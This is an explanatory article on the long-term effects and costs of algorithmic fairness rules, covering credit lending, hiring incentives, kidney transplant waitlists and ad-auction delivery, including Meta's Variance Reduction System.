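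They also prove that a profit-maximizing lender never causes active harm, provided that every loan it finds profitable also raises the borrower's expected score. That condition is plausible for a bank that loses the whole loan on a default and earns only interest on a repayment, but it fails for a lender that profits from risky loans. For example, a bank that gains 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default would expect to profit from lending to someone with a 40 percent chance of repaying, even though that borrower's score would fall by an average of 60 points.

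### What parity did on the credit-score data

Demographic parity is most likely to cause active harm when the disadvantaged group is small. Suppose group A is five times as large as group B, and 90 percent of group A's members repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.7. Under demographic parity, the lender earns more by approving 90 percent of each group than by refusing good applicants in group A. Group B's average score falls by 2.25 points as a result. Equal opportunity would have almost the same effect, because the lender would again approve about 90 percent of group B.

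Equal opportunity can also err by reducing lending to a group. In the earlier example, the bank refused four applicants who were certain to repay, and each would have gained 75 points from a loan. Demographic parity never reduces lending to a group if the lender already approves a smaller share of that group.

Liu and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using a simulated population that was 18 percent Black and 82 percent white. When the lender lost four times as much on a default as it gained on a repayment, demographic parity caused active harm by lowering the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity changed their scores by about as much as profit maximization did, and neither caused active harm. When the lender lost ten times as much, and so required a repayment probability of about 91 percent, none of the rules caused active harm.

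The experiment uses real score distributions and repayment rates, but the score changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions. The data count people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within 18 to 24 months, so they do not show how a new loan affected anyone's finances. The experiment is good evidence that the danger exists for realistic groups, but it does not show that parity has lowered anyone's score.

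### Who supplies the outcome curve

The results depend heavily on the assumed penalty for default. If a default lowered scores by 300 points instead of 150, borrowers would break even at 0.8, the same as the lender. The 30 applicants in group B at 0.7 would then each lose 37.5 points on average, and the best number of loans for the group would fall from 50 to 20.

The credit bureau largely determines these penalties, so it also affects whether a bank's fairness rule appears to help. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) treats the bureau's scoring formula as a separate policy and simulates changing it together with the bank's thresholds. The effect on the bank's expected profit depended on its fairness criterion.

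A credit score is also an imperfect measure of welfare. The lowest possible score in the data is 300, so a borrower who starts at 350 can lose only 50 points. Under the formula, a loan raises this borrower's expected score whenever the probability of repayment is above 40 percent, although a default may hurt them as much as anyone else.

Averages can also hide large individual losses. When the lender increases its loans to group B from 20 to 50, the group's average rises by 2.25 points, but about nine of the new borrowers default and lose 150 points each.

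Parity is also more likely to raise a group's scores if the lender underestimates the group's ability to repay. If the 30 applicants with an estimated repayment probability of 0.7 actually had a probability of 0.9, as in the earlier example of missing rent records, making 50 loans would raise the group's average by 26.25 points instead of 12.75. But if their true probability were 0.6, the same 50 loans would raise it by only 6 points, less than the 10.5 from making 20 loans.

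A lender with a reliable outcome curve can use it directly to set an approval rate. Liu and colleagues propose choosing the rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most while keeping lost profit within a limit. In the example, a lender willing to give up 15 in profit would make 50 loans in group B, and one willing to give up 5 would make 30. The rule doesn't depend on how many people the lender approves in group A, so it may leave a gap between the groups' approval rates.

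### How preferential hiring affects the incentive to learn

The one-step model takes each person's chance of success as given. But people may decide whether to acquire skills based on how they expect employers to treat them. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed that this response can defeat the purpose of requiring employers to promote two groups at equal rates.

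In a numerical version of their model, workers can pay to become qualified for a better job worth 0.8 to them. The cost differs among workers and is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. Employers gain 1 by promoting a qualified worker and lose 4 by promoting an unqualified one, but they see only a test result. Qualified workers pass 60 percent of the time, and unqualified workers fail 90 percent of the time. All other results are unclear.

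Employers benefit from promoting a group's members with unclear results only if at least half of the group is qualified. Suppose employers believe that at least half of group W is qualified, so they promote its members with unclear results. Qualified members are then certain of promotion and unqualified members have a 10 percent chance, so becoming qualified is worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and 72 percent of the group does it. If employers believe that less than half of group B is qualified and promote only those who pass, becoming qualified is worth 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, and 48 percent do it. Both beliefs prove correct, even though the groups started the same.

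Without intervention, employers promote about 75 percent of group W and 29 percent of group B. Suppose the government requires equal promotion rates and group B makes up a tenth of the workforce. The cheapest way for employers to comply is to leave group W's standard alone and promote everyone in group B whose test result is unclear and 46 percent of those who fail. This reduces the advantage of being qualified, so the qualified share of group B falls from 48 to 39 percent. Employers then have to promote even more people who fail, and the qualified share eventually settles at 28 percent. Coate and Loury call this a *patronizing equilibrium*.

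The requirement works better if a stricter standard always reduces the share of workers promoted, even after allowing for its effect on how many become qualified. Equal promotion rates then imply equal standards, so both groups have the same incentive to become qualified and do so at the same rate. Coate and Loury suggest that this condition is likely to hold when the test is a weak measure of skill, or when acquiring the skill is a poor investment for the average worker.

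The harm in the example is specific to demographic parity. A worker's incentive to acquire the skill depends on how much it raises the chance of promotion, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Equalized odds would make this difference the same for both groups. Even equal opportunity would be enough here, since employers would start promoting group B workers with unclear results, and the group's qualified share would rise to 72 percent. But to enforce either criterion, a regulator would need to know which rejected workers were qualified, and in Coate and Loury's model it can observe only promotions.

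They recommend paying workers from the disadvantaged group a bonus for reaching the better job, because this raises the return to skill at any standard employers set. A large subsidy to employers can backfire by leading them to lower the standard too far. If employers promote nobody from a group, however, a bonus gives its members no reason to invest in skill, and a promotion requirement may be the only way to get them to start investing.

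*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its model, firms must meet a parity requirement only in an entry-level market, and after that they hire workers on their records of performance. A group's reputation is the share of its members who perform well, and a better reputation makes it easier for the next generation to acquire skills. Parity at entry therefore starts a cycle of improvement that continues until the groups are equal and the requirement no longer affects hiring. If firms also have unlimited demand for skilled workers at the highest wage, everyone does at least as well as they would without the requirement, and some do better.

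The models differ mainly in what employers can see. In Hu and Chen's model, employers see how much each worker has invested in education, so even a lower standard rewards only people who meet it. In Coate and Loury's model, employers see a noisy test result, so a lower standard lets in people who invested nothing. Which model is more accurate probably depends on the occupation.

Laboratory evidence is more favorable to employer subsidies than Coate and Loury's warning might suggest. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) paid participants acting as firms to hire workers from a group that faced discrimination. The subsidies practically eliminated discrimination, and their size and duration made little difference. However, workers in a short experiment do not choose years of schooling, so the result is weak evidence about long-term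 investment in skills.

### Why a one-step result may reverse

A loan that lowers a borrower's expected score at first can still help later. A borrower with a 0.65 probability of repaying loses an average of 3.75 points from one loan. But suppose that repaying raises this probability to 0.85 and qualifies the borrower for a second loan, with an expected gain of 41.25 points. If a borrower who defaults can't get the second loan, the expected change over both rounds is −3.75 + 0.65 × 41.25, a gain of about 23 points.

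A loan with an expected gain today can also be worse for the borrower, on average, than waiting. A borrower with a 0.7 probability of repaying gains 7.5 points on average from a loan today. If a rise in income would lift that probability to 0.85 by next year anyway, waiting gives an expected gain of 41.25 points. Borrowing now gives 7.5 + 0.7 × 41.25, or about 36 points, because a default would rule out next year's loan.

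Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, studied decisions that repeat indefinitely. Let q be the qualified share of a group, k the share of qualified people who remain qualified, and m the share of unqualified people who become qualified. Then

q(next round) = kq + m(1 − q)

Both k and m depend on whom the institution approves. Approval may give people resources or encouragement, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. It may also make them complacent, which they call the "lack of motivation" effect.

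Suppose 90 percent of qualified people stay qualified after approval and 70 percent after refusal, while 40 percent of unqualified people become qualified after approval and 20 percent after refusal. This is a leg-up effect. Swapping the approval and refusal figures gives a lack of motivation effect. The table shows the value at which q settles if approval rates stay fixed.

| Effect of approval | Approve 50% of qualified and 10% of unqualified people | Approve 80% of qualified and 30% of unqualified people |
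|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 52% | 65% |
| Lack of motivation | 66% | 57% |

The same increase in approvals can therefore raise or lower a group's long-term qualification, so a fairness constraint can narrow or widen the gap between groups, as Zhang and colleagues found. According to VentureBeat, they conclude that constraints help only when the leg-up effect is stronger than the loss of motivation, and that otherwise institutions should combine them with measures to counter that loss.

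Fairness in each round does not guarantee fairness over time. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes simulations in which a lender satisfied equal opportunity at every step but not across all steps combined. Suppose a lender approves 50 percent of future repayers in both groups in the first year and 90 percent in the second. If group A has 100 repayers in the first year and 300 in the second, and group B has 300 and then 100, the lender approves 80 percent of group A's repayers overall but only 60 percent of group B's.

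Simulations also suggest that closing an approval gap may not close the gap in credit scores. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a fairer model narrowed the approval gap over several lending cycles, but the disadvantaged group's scores barely improved under either model. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) warns that fairness at each step can widen the score gap. It also criticizes earlier simulations for assuming that repayment depends only on a person's score. Its own simulation adds a hidden trait, conscientiousness, that also affects repayment.

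These programs show what follows from assumptions about how people respond, but not whether those assumptions are true. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) explains that credit datasets don't help much because they are snapshots of applicants under a single lending rule and contain no information about how people would respond to another.

### Evidence from real outcomes

Few studies follow people after a fairness intervention. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes field experiments on automated decision systems as still at an early stage. Some of the best evidence on later outcomes comes from kidney transplants in the United States.

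Doctors use a formula to estimate kidney function, which can determine when a patient joins the transplant waiting list. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* that the formula used to include an adjustment that made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than those of other patients with the same test result, age and sex. The national transplant network banned the adjustment in July 2022. In January 2023 it began requiring hospitals to credit Black candidates with the waiting time they had lost.

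Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues analyzed 181,314 transplant candidates before and after the 2023 change, HealthDay reports. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then leveled off, as one might expect from a one-time correction. The study was not randomized, so other changes in transplant care could explain part of the increase.

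Many eligible patients may not have benefited. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that only 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital received extra waiting time, and that another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records.

The transplant policy corrected a biased measurement and compensated people for its effects, without requiring equal transplant rates. It is therefore more direct evidence for correcting known errors than for requiring parity. A transplant is also more clearly a benefit than a loan that may end in default.

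*Fairness Theatre* (2026) evaluated fairness adjustments to commercial systems that warn advisors at American colleges about struggling students, and found that no method consistently improved equity. Adjustments could satisfy the metrics on a college's dashboard while the burdens on students stayed the same or grew. Part of the problem was a shortage of advisors, which adjusting the predictions cannot fix.

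### What data would settle the question

A lender could estimate the outcome curve for loans by randomly approving some applicants just below its usual threshold and following both them and similar applicants it refused. Under the assumed score changes, it would need about 760 loans to people at 0.7 to distinguish an average gain of 7.5 points from zero by two standard errors. It would need more if the scores of refused applicants also changed. At an expected loss of 0.5 per loan, the 760 loans would cost the lender about 380.

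*Simulating Eutopia* objects that measuring long-term harm means using rules that researchers expect to fail, which is unethical and conflicts with fair-lending regulations. A trial limited to people the lender expects to benefit, such as those between 2/3 and 0.8, would avoid much of the ethical problem, but it would reveal little about the riskier borrowers whom demographic parity may harm most.

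Researchers should also measure more than credit scores. J-PAL's *The Impact of a Women-Specific Credit Scoring Model* describes a planned evaluation with a bank in the Dominican Republic, where women have trouble building credit histories partly because the law treats a husband as the owner of family property. The researchers plan to measure women's access to credit, control over assets, work, and exposure to violence by their partners. J-PAL notes that there is little research on what happens when lenders approve women whom traditional screening would reject.

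Even a good trial of individual loans would miss the incentive effects that Coate and Loury describe, because people make decisions about schooling and saving based on the rules they expect to face. To detect these effects, researchers would have to compare whole labor or credit markets that adopt a rule at different times, and follow people who have not yet applied. They would also have to keep measuring after the rule ends, because Hu and Chen predict that the gains will last, while Coate and Loury show that they may not.

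## Who pays for fairness in advertising auctions

Many people never apply for a job because they never hear about it. On platforms such as Facebook, automated auctions determine who sees a job advertisement. Making these auctions fairer can reduce the platform's revenue, raise the employer's costs or reduce the number of users who see the advertisement. The wording of a fairness rule affects which of these groups bears the loss.

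### How the auction works

When a user opens a page with an ad slot, the platform compares the ads aimed at that user. Advertisers often pay only for clicks, so the platform multiplies each bid by the estimated chance that the user will click. A $1 bid with a 2 percent chance of a click is worth 2 cents, so it loses to a 50-cent bid with a 5 percent chance, which is worth 2.5 cents. Facebook also counts an ad's quality and relevance to the user, and calls the combined score "total value" (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, *Discrimination through optimization*, 2019). Advertisers usually choose only an audience, a budget and a goal, and the platform bids for them.

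An employer that asks to reach men and women equally can still reach mostly men. If the platform predicts that men are more likely to click, the same bid per click is worth more to the platform for a man than for a woman. Delivery can be skewed even when both are equally likely to click, because other advertisers, such as cosmetics companies, may bid more for women. Suppose the employer's bid is worth 3 cents for any user, while the best rival bid is worth 2 cents for men and 4 cents for women. The employer then wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. Researchers call this effect of rival bids *competitive spillover*.

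### Evidence of skewed delivery

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) studied a Facebook advertisement for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A small careers website ran it in 191 countries and aimed it at men and women aged 18 and over. The website started with a maximum bid of 20 cents per click and raised it to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries where too few people had seen the advertisement.

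Men received about 2.53 million *impressions*, or individual showings, which was 28 percent more than the 1.98 million shown to women. Among people aged 35 to 44, men received 45 percent more. The gap in *reach*, the number of different people who saw the advertisement, was probably even larger, because women who saw it tended to see it more often than men did.

Women clicked 0.167 percent of the time and men 0.131 percent, so accurate click predictions would have favored women. Women also used Facebook more than men. The gap in reach was not significantly related to a country's wealth, women's education and employment there, or its score on a World Bank index of gender equality.

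Lambrecht and Tucker think the most likely cause is price. Facebook's recommended bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, with the largest premium for women aged 25 to 44. Advertisers may pay more to reach women because women are more likely to buy. In data from an online retailer, women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts. Lambrecht and Tucker call this explanation suggestive, because they could not observe how Facebook's algorithm worked.

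Men also received more impressions than women in smaller American campaigns on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter. The gap was widest on Instagram, where men received 9,595 impressions and women received 1,560, but men were more likely to click there.

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on their own Facebook advertisements to test several possible causes. They first ran the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55 percent male at the lowest budgets and under 45 percent male at the highest, as would be expected if women are more expensive to reach.

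They then kept the budget and target audience the same and changed the content. A bodybuilding advertisement reached an audience that was over 75 percent male, and a cosmetics advertisement reached one that was over 90 percent female. To find out whether users' reactions caused this, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all American users, the invisible masculine pictures still reached an audience with a clearly higher share of men than the invisible feminine ones. Facebook's software was therefore probably classifying the pictures automatically and predicting who would be interested.

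Real job listings showed large differences too. The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each. Because Facebook does not report users' race, the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build a target audience whose Black and white members lived in different media markets, then inferred race from location. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience over 90 percent male and over 70 percent white, while those for janitors reached one over 65 percent female and over 75 percent Black. Competition from other advertisers cannot explain these differences, because the job advertisements all ran at the same time with the same budget and target audience. In a similar test of housing advertisements, the Black share of the audience reached ranged from 51 to over 72 percent.

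These results show that stopping employers from targeting by sex or race is not enough to prevent the skew. They come from particular advertisements, so they do not show how large the skew is for job advertisements in general.

The two causes of skew also raise different questions of fairness. In advertising, equal opportunity means reaching the same share of each group's potential clickers. The careers advertisement probably failed both equal opportunity and demographic parity, because it reached fewer women although women were more interested. If women really are less likely to click on advertisements for lumber jobs, a skewed audience may satisfy equal opportunity while violating demographic parity. Someone who thinks past exclusion explains women's lower interest may still object to the skew.

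### When parity means that nobody sees the job

The following example shows how a parity rule can backfire. A platform can show one advertisement to each of 50 men and 50 women. An employer pays 1 for each person who sees its job advertisement. Other advertisers pay 0.8 for each man and 1.3 for each woman.

| Rule | Men who see the job | Women who see the job | Platform's revenue | Cost to the platform |
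|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 50 | 0 | 115 | 0 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0 | 105 | 10 |
| Demographic parity with 50 showings | 25 | 25 | 102.5 | 12.5 |
| Show the job to everyone | 50 | 50 | 100 | 15 |

Without a fairness requirement, the platform earns 50 by showing the job advertisement to the men and 65 by showing other advertisements to the women. Demographic parity requires it to show the job advertisement to equal numbers of men and women. Removing a man from the audience costs the platform 0.2 and adding a woman costs 0.3, so it removes all the men. In this case of leveling down, the men lose 50 chances to see the job, the women gain none, the employer loses its whole audience, and the platform loses money.

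The result depends on how much more other advertisers pay for women. If they paid 1.1 instead of 1.3, adding a woman would cost the platform only 0.1, and it would show the job to everyone. The result changes at 1.2, where the other advertisers' average price for men and women equals the employer's price.

A looser rule can help women more than full parity does. Suppose women have to see the job at no less than 60 percent of the men's rate. The platform then needs to add 0.6 women for each man who sees it, which costs 0.18, less than the 0.2 it would lose by removing the man. It therefore shows the job to 50 men and 30 women and earns 106.

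A regulator could instead keep full parity and require the platform to show the job 50 times, as it would have without the rule. This costs the platform 2.5 more than parity alone, but 25 women see the job. The number of men who see it still falls from 50 to 25, so men bear part of the burden too.

### Simulated costs under four conditions

Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, simulated this problem with users who differ in how likely they are to click. Their platform decides whether to show each user a particular advertisement for something important, such as a job or a home. If a click is worth α to the platform and the user clicks with probability p, showing the advertisement is worth αp. Showing something else is worth β. Without a fairness requirement, the platform therefore shows the advertisement to everyone for whom

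p > β/α

The researchers simulated 1,000 men and 1,000 women and repeated each simulation 30 times. Most users had almost no chance of clicking the advertisement, and a few had a high chance. The average for men was 4.8 percent. In this model, a user benefits just by seeing the advertisement.

| Scenario | Difference between men and women | Cost of fairness to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
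| B | Other advertisements are worth more for women | Equal under every criterion; rises with the difference, then falls |
| C | Women are less likely to click | Up to 4% under demographic parity; about 0.01% under predictive parity |
| D | Both of the above | Highest under demographic parity when other advertisements are worth the same for both sexes; rises with that difference, then falls |

Equal opportunity costs almost as little as predictive parity in scenario C because a platform with no fairness requirement already comes close to satisfying both. In the most extreme case, by the model's formulas, such a platform shows the job ad to about 16 percent of men and 2 percent of women. But about 29 percent of the men and 28 percent of the women who see it click, which is close to predictive parity. The platform also reaches about 97 percent of the potential clickers in each group, which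 nearly satisfies equal opportunity.

Demographic parity requires a much larger change. The platform's best response is to show the job to about 13 percent of each group. Many more women see it, but hardly any of the additional women would click. Whether this is worth losing 4 percent of the platform's utility depends on whether seeing a job advertisement helps someone who ignores it. It might, for example, if repeated exposure gradually changes which careers women consider. The choice of criterion matters in practice because demographic parity is the standard behind the Variance Reduction System that Facebook's owner, Meta, adopted in a legal settlement.

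The 4 percent applies only to auctions in which the job advertisement competes, not to the platform's entire revenue. Fairness also costs more when users are more interested in the advertisement. Losses were larger in a second set of simulations, in which men clicked about 28 percent of the time on average.

Scenario B works like the example with 50 men and 50 women. Suppose a click is worth 0.2 to the platform, and other ads are worth 0.03 for men and 0.1 for women. The formulas imply that, without a fairness requirement, about 9.0 percent of men and 3.4 percent of women see the job ad. Under parity, about 5.5 percent of each group see it, so women gain and men lose. But if other ads are worth about 0.35 or more for women, the platform does best under parity by showing the job ad to nobody.

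Baumann and colleagues then repeated the simulations with an added rule that the job advertisement could not be shown fewer times in total. Women saw the job advertisement more often than without any fairness requirement, and men saw it less often. The platform lost more than under parity alone, especially in the scenarios with competitive spillover, and its loss kept growing as other advertisements became more valuable for women.

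The researchers conclude that this rule shifts the cost of fairness from users to the platform. They caution that the platform could pass the cost on to advertisers unless regulators prevent it. They recommend that auditors check how a platform achieves parity and who pays for it. The study also appears in Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025).

These percentages illustrate how the cost varies and are not estimates for any actual platform. In the model, the platform predicts clicks accurately and other advertisements are worth the same for every woman. In reality, some women are cheaper to reach than others, and a platform could reduce its losses by showing the job advertisement to those women first.

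Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distributive Justice*, extended the model to include whether users understand an advertisement. In their version, the platform maximizes its economic utility minus a small penalty when people misunderstand or never see the advertisement. Fairness requirements reduced this combined utility by 0.1 to 2 percent. Without these requirements, the groups' chances of seeing the advertisement differed by more than 10 percentage points in some simulations.

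Equal opportunity caused the largest loss in this study, whereas demographic parity caused the largest loss in scenario C. The two results are compatible because Quaresmini and colleagues gave both groups the same distribution of click probabilities, and demographic parity causes a large loss in scenario C because those distributions differ. Their losses also include users' understanding as well as revenue, since both are part of the platform's utility.

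### Auctions with fairness built in

A platform can enforce fairness by adjusting the bids it compares. In the example with 50 showings, it could add 0.3 to the employer's bid for each woman and subtract 0.2 for each man. The job advertisement would then tie with the others for both groups, and the platform could break the ties so that 25 men and 25 women see it. If the employer still pays 1 per showing, the platform pays for the adjustment.

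*Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019) presents an optimal auction for a large class of fairness constraints. It builds on the economist Roger Myerson's work on how a seller can design an auction to earn as much as possible. Finding the right settings is difficult because a method that improves them step by step could get stuck at a solution that is only better than its neighbors, so the paper reformulates the problem to prevent this. In tests on auction data from Yahoo, each advertiser reached different types of users evenly. The platform lost a little revenue, and the size of each advertiser's audience changed slightly.

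Other designs aim for *individual fairness*, which requires treating similar people similarly, rather than for equal rates across groups. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) explains why an ordinary auction can violate it. Suppose one advertiser bids 1.00 for Alice and 0.99 for Bob, while another bids 0.99 for Alice and 1.00 for Bob. Alice sees only the first advertiser's ad and Bob sees only the second's, even though the bids are almost identical.

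One solution is to give each advertisement a chance of winning proportional to its bid. Alice and Bob would then each see either advertisement about half the time, and the total value of the winning bids would fall by only 0.5 percent. The loss is larger when the bids for a user are far apart, and would be about 8 percent with bids of 1.00 and 0.10.

Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, measure this loss by an auction's *fair value*:

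fair value = (expected sum of winning bids under the fair auction) / (sum of the highest bids for each user)

In the example with 50 men and 50 women, the fair value is 105/115, or 91 percent, under parity alone and 89 percent with 50 required showings. The sum of winning bids reflects both what advertisers think their showings are worth and what the platform might earn. A lower fair value can therefore mean a loss for the advertisers or the platform, depending on the prices.

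One of the two requirements in their design limits the total difference between what similar people see within a category such as jobs, because many small differences can add up. Suppose Bob sees each of ten high-paying jobs 7 percent of the time and each of ten low-paying jobs 3 percent of the time, while Alice sees each of the 20 jobs 5 percent of the time. The rates differ by only 2 percentage points for each job, but Bob sees a high-paying job 70 percent of the time and Alice only 50 percent.

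Across categories, users can say which kinds of advertisement they care about, and each user must see at least as many advertisements of their chosen kinds as any other user does. Chawla and colleagues defend this rule with an example in which Alice and Bob are equally qualified for a credit card, but Bob also wants daycare. Requiring them to see the same number of credit card advertisements could mean hiding daycare advertisements from Bob or good credit offers from Alice, which would help neither of them.

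Chawla and colleagues prove that their auctions come close to the highest utility possible within a class of fair auctions. The platform does not have to know which users count as similar, because it can rely on advertisers to bid similarly for similar people, which puts much of the responsibility on advertisers. If they bid very differently for similar people, no auction can both treat those people similarly and come close to the highest utility possible without a fairness constraint.

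The design also permits some of the skew that Lambrecht and Tucker found. A woman interested in both jobs and household goods could see fewer job advertisements than a man interested only in jobs, as long as she sees enough advertisements from the two categories combined. A regulator who cares specifically about access to jobs would need a stricter rule.

Ali and colleagues suggest two simpler options. A platform could show job and housing advertisements to a random sample of the chosen audience. This would end the skew, but many of the people who saw the advertisements would have no interest in them. Or the platform could move these advertisements to a separate listing service, where users would have to look for them.

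### When advertisers pay

Employers can also correct a skewed audience themselves by bidding more for the people they are failing to reach. Baumann and colleagues cite proposals to change how advertisers bid, including work by Alexander Peysakhovich, Christian Kroer and Nicolas Usunier, and Milad Nasr and Michael Tschantz's work on bidding strategies with nondiscrimination constraints. They explain that an advertiser could adjust its bid according to the user's gender. They argue that when the platform does the bidding, it is responsible for making these adjustments.

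Now suppose that the employer in the example pays only what the next-best advertiser would have paid, as in many auctions. Reaching 50 men costs the employer 40, while reaching 25 men and 25 women costs it 52.5. The difference of 12.5 is what the platform would lose if it had to provide the balanced audience without charging more. Changing who adjusts the bids therefore changes who pays the 12.5, but not the amount.

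The employer may not be willing to pay for a balanced audience. Fifty showings are worth 50 to it, so it would lose 2.5 and would do better not to advertise. Then nobody would see the job, just as when the platform meets a parity requirement by removing everyone from the audience. The employer would stay if it valued a diverse pool of applicants enough, or if someone paid it a subsidy of at least 2.5.

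*Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?* uses a theoretical model in which advertisers adjust their spending when a platform changes its auction to reduce skew. Studies that hold bids fixed, such as the one by Baumann and colleagues, can miss the revenue a platform loses when advertisers leave and the revenue it gains when they bid more.

Antidiscrimination rules can also prevent employers from correcting the skew. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women so that equal numbers would see the careers advertisement, but Facebook rejected them because its rules prohibited job advertisements that excluded either sex. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms offer advertisers a way to balance an audience automatically.

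If a public agency with a fixed budget spends more to balance the audience for its advertisements, it can no longer afford to reach some people. Baumann and colleagues describe research by Allison Koenecke and others on advertising American food benefits online, where ads cost more to show to Spanish speakers than to English speakers. Suppose an agency has $12,000 and spends $20 to enroll each English speaker and $40 to enroll each Spanish speaker. It could enroll 600 English speakers, or 200 people from each group. The second choice enrolls 200 Spanish speakers but 200 fewer people overall. According to Baumann and colleagues, the research found broad public support for giving fairness priority over efficiency in such cases.

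## What Meta's fairness system did to reach and advertising costs

In early 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began using its Variance Reduction System (VRS) to adjust its ad auctions so that American housing ads would reach a more balanced audience. Its engineers describe VRS as the first large-scale system of its kind to cover more than one protected trait. Meta's own tests and an outside reviewer's checks measured only how evenly the ads were spread. Independent researchers later measured changes in the size of the audience and the price of reaching it.

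### The settlement

The US Department of Justice sued Meta in June 2022. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the complaint alleged that Meta discriminated against users by race, sex and other traits that the Fair Housing Act protects. One allegation was that Meta's algorithms relied partly on those traits to select who saw housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled the same month.

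Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the highest the law then allowed. It also stopped housing advertisers from using a tool that found people similar to their existing customers, and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities by race and sex. The penalty was trivial for Meta, so the new system was the important part of the settlement. In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on numerical targets for the system, and the department announced that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026.

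### How the settlement measures a skewed audience

The targets concern *variance*, which here has nothing to do with the statistical term of the same name. It measures how far the audience that saw an ad differs from the *eligible audience*, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. For each ad,

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share of group g − delivered share of group g|

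The delivered share is the group's share of the ad's impressions. The eligible share is the group's share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience received in those 30 days. Meta calculates variance once for sex, with two groups, and once for race, with four: Black, Hispanic, white and other.

Suppose the eligible audience for an apartment ad consists of 100 men and 100 women. In the past month the men saw 30 ads each and the women 20 each, so the men received 3,000 of the 5,000 impressions and their eligible share is 60 percent. If Meta then shows the apartment ad 750 times to men and 250 times to women, the variance is ½ × (|0.60 − 0.75| + |0.40 − 0.25|), or 15 percent. Moving 150 of the 1,000 impressions from men to women would reduce the variance to zero, but men would still see the ad 600 times and women 400 times, even though the audience has equal numbers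 of each.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), Meta's own account of the system, suggests that this standard can count as either equal opportunity or demographic parity. It resembles equal opportunity if fitting the advertiser's criteria makes a user "qualified" to see the ad. But many people who fit the criteria aren't looking for a home, and the measure ignores how interested they are, so it is closer to demographic parity.

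The settlement sets targets for *coverage*, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at most 10 percent or at most 5 percent, so it does not require low variance for every ad. The targets rose during 2023 and then stayed fixed.

### Adjusting bids without seeing race or sex

Meta needs information about race and sex to measure variance. It uses the sex that users report in their profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes, using census data. It adds random noise to the totals to make it harder to work out any individual's race. The part of the system that adjusts bids does not receive individual users' race or sex.

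In each auction, the VRS can multiply the advertiser's bid by a fixed number:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score

An ad with a bid worth 2 cents and a quality score worth 1 cent needs a multiplier of 1.5 on its bid to match the strongest rival's total bid of 4 cents. Meta chose an upward multiplier that would move a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40 percent of the time. It also tested a downward multiplier that would move a housing ad to the bottom about 85 percent of the time.

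The system chooses which to use based on two inputs. One is a list of numbers summarizing the user's activity, produced by a model that predicts clicks without using race or sex as an input. The other is the direction of the ad's current imbalance, for example that it has reached too few women.

Timmaraju and colleagues trained this part of the system on simulated auctions. They raised bids at random, grouped the resulting impressions into batches and gave each batch a single score, the number of impressions that went to underserved groups minus the number that went to others. If women are underserved and seven of a batch's ten impressions go to women, the score is 4. The score doesn't reveal which users were women, but over many batches the model can learn which patterns of activity go with high scores, and so which users probably belong to the underserved group. Wilms and Heitz similarly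 found that an algorithm applied different thresholds to two groups without access to group membership.

The system uses separate models for sex and race, and it raises a bid only if both models indicate that it should. The version that can also lower bids does so in every other case. If an ad had reached too few men and too few white users, and both models were accurate, this version would raise the bid for white men and lower it for white women, Black men and Black women. This rule could easily shrink an ad's total audience.

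### Meta's test and the outside reviewer

Meta tested both versions on its platforms for two weeks. Timmaraju and colleagues report how much each reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10 percent, counting only ads with at least 300 impressions.

| Version | Reduction for sex | Reduction for race |
|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 54% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 76% | 54% |

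If 20 percent of ads had exceeded the limit for race, the second version would have cut that share to about 9 percent. The results were weaker than in Meta's simulations, where the same version achieved reductions of 92 and 68 percent. Meta's paper gives no figures for costs or the number of people who saw the ads.

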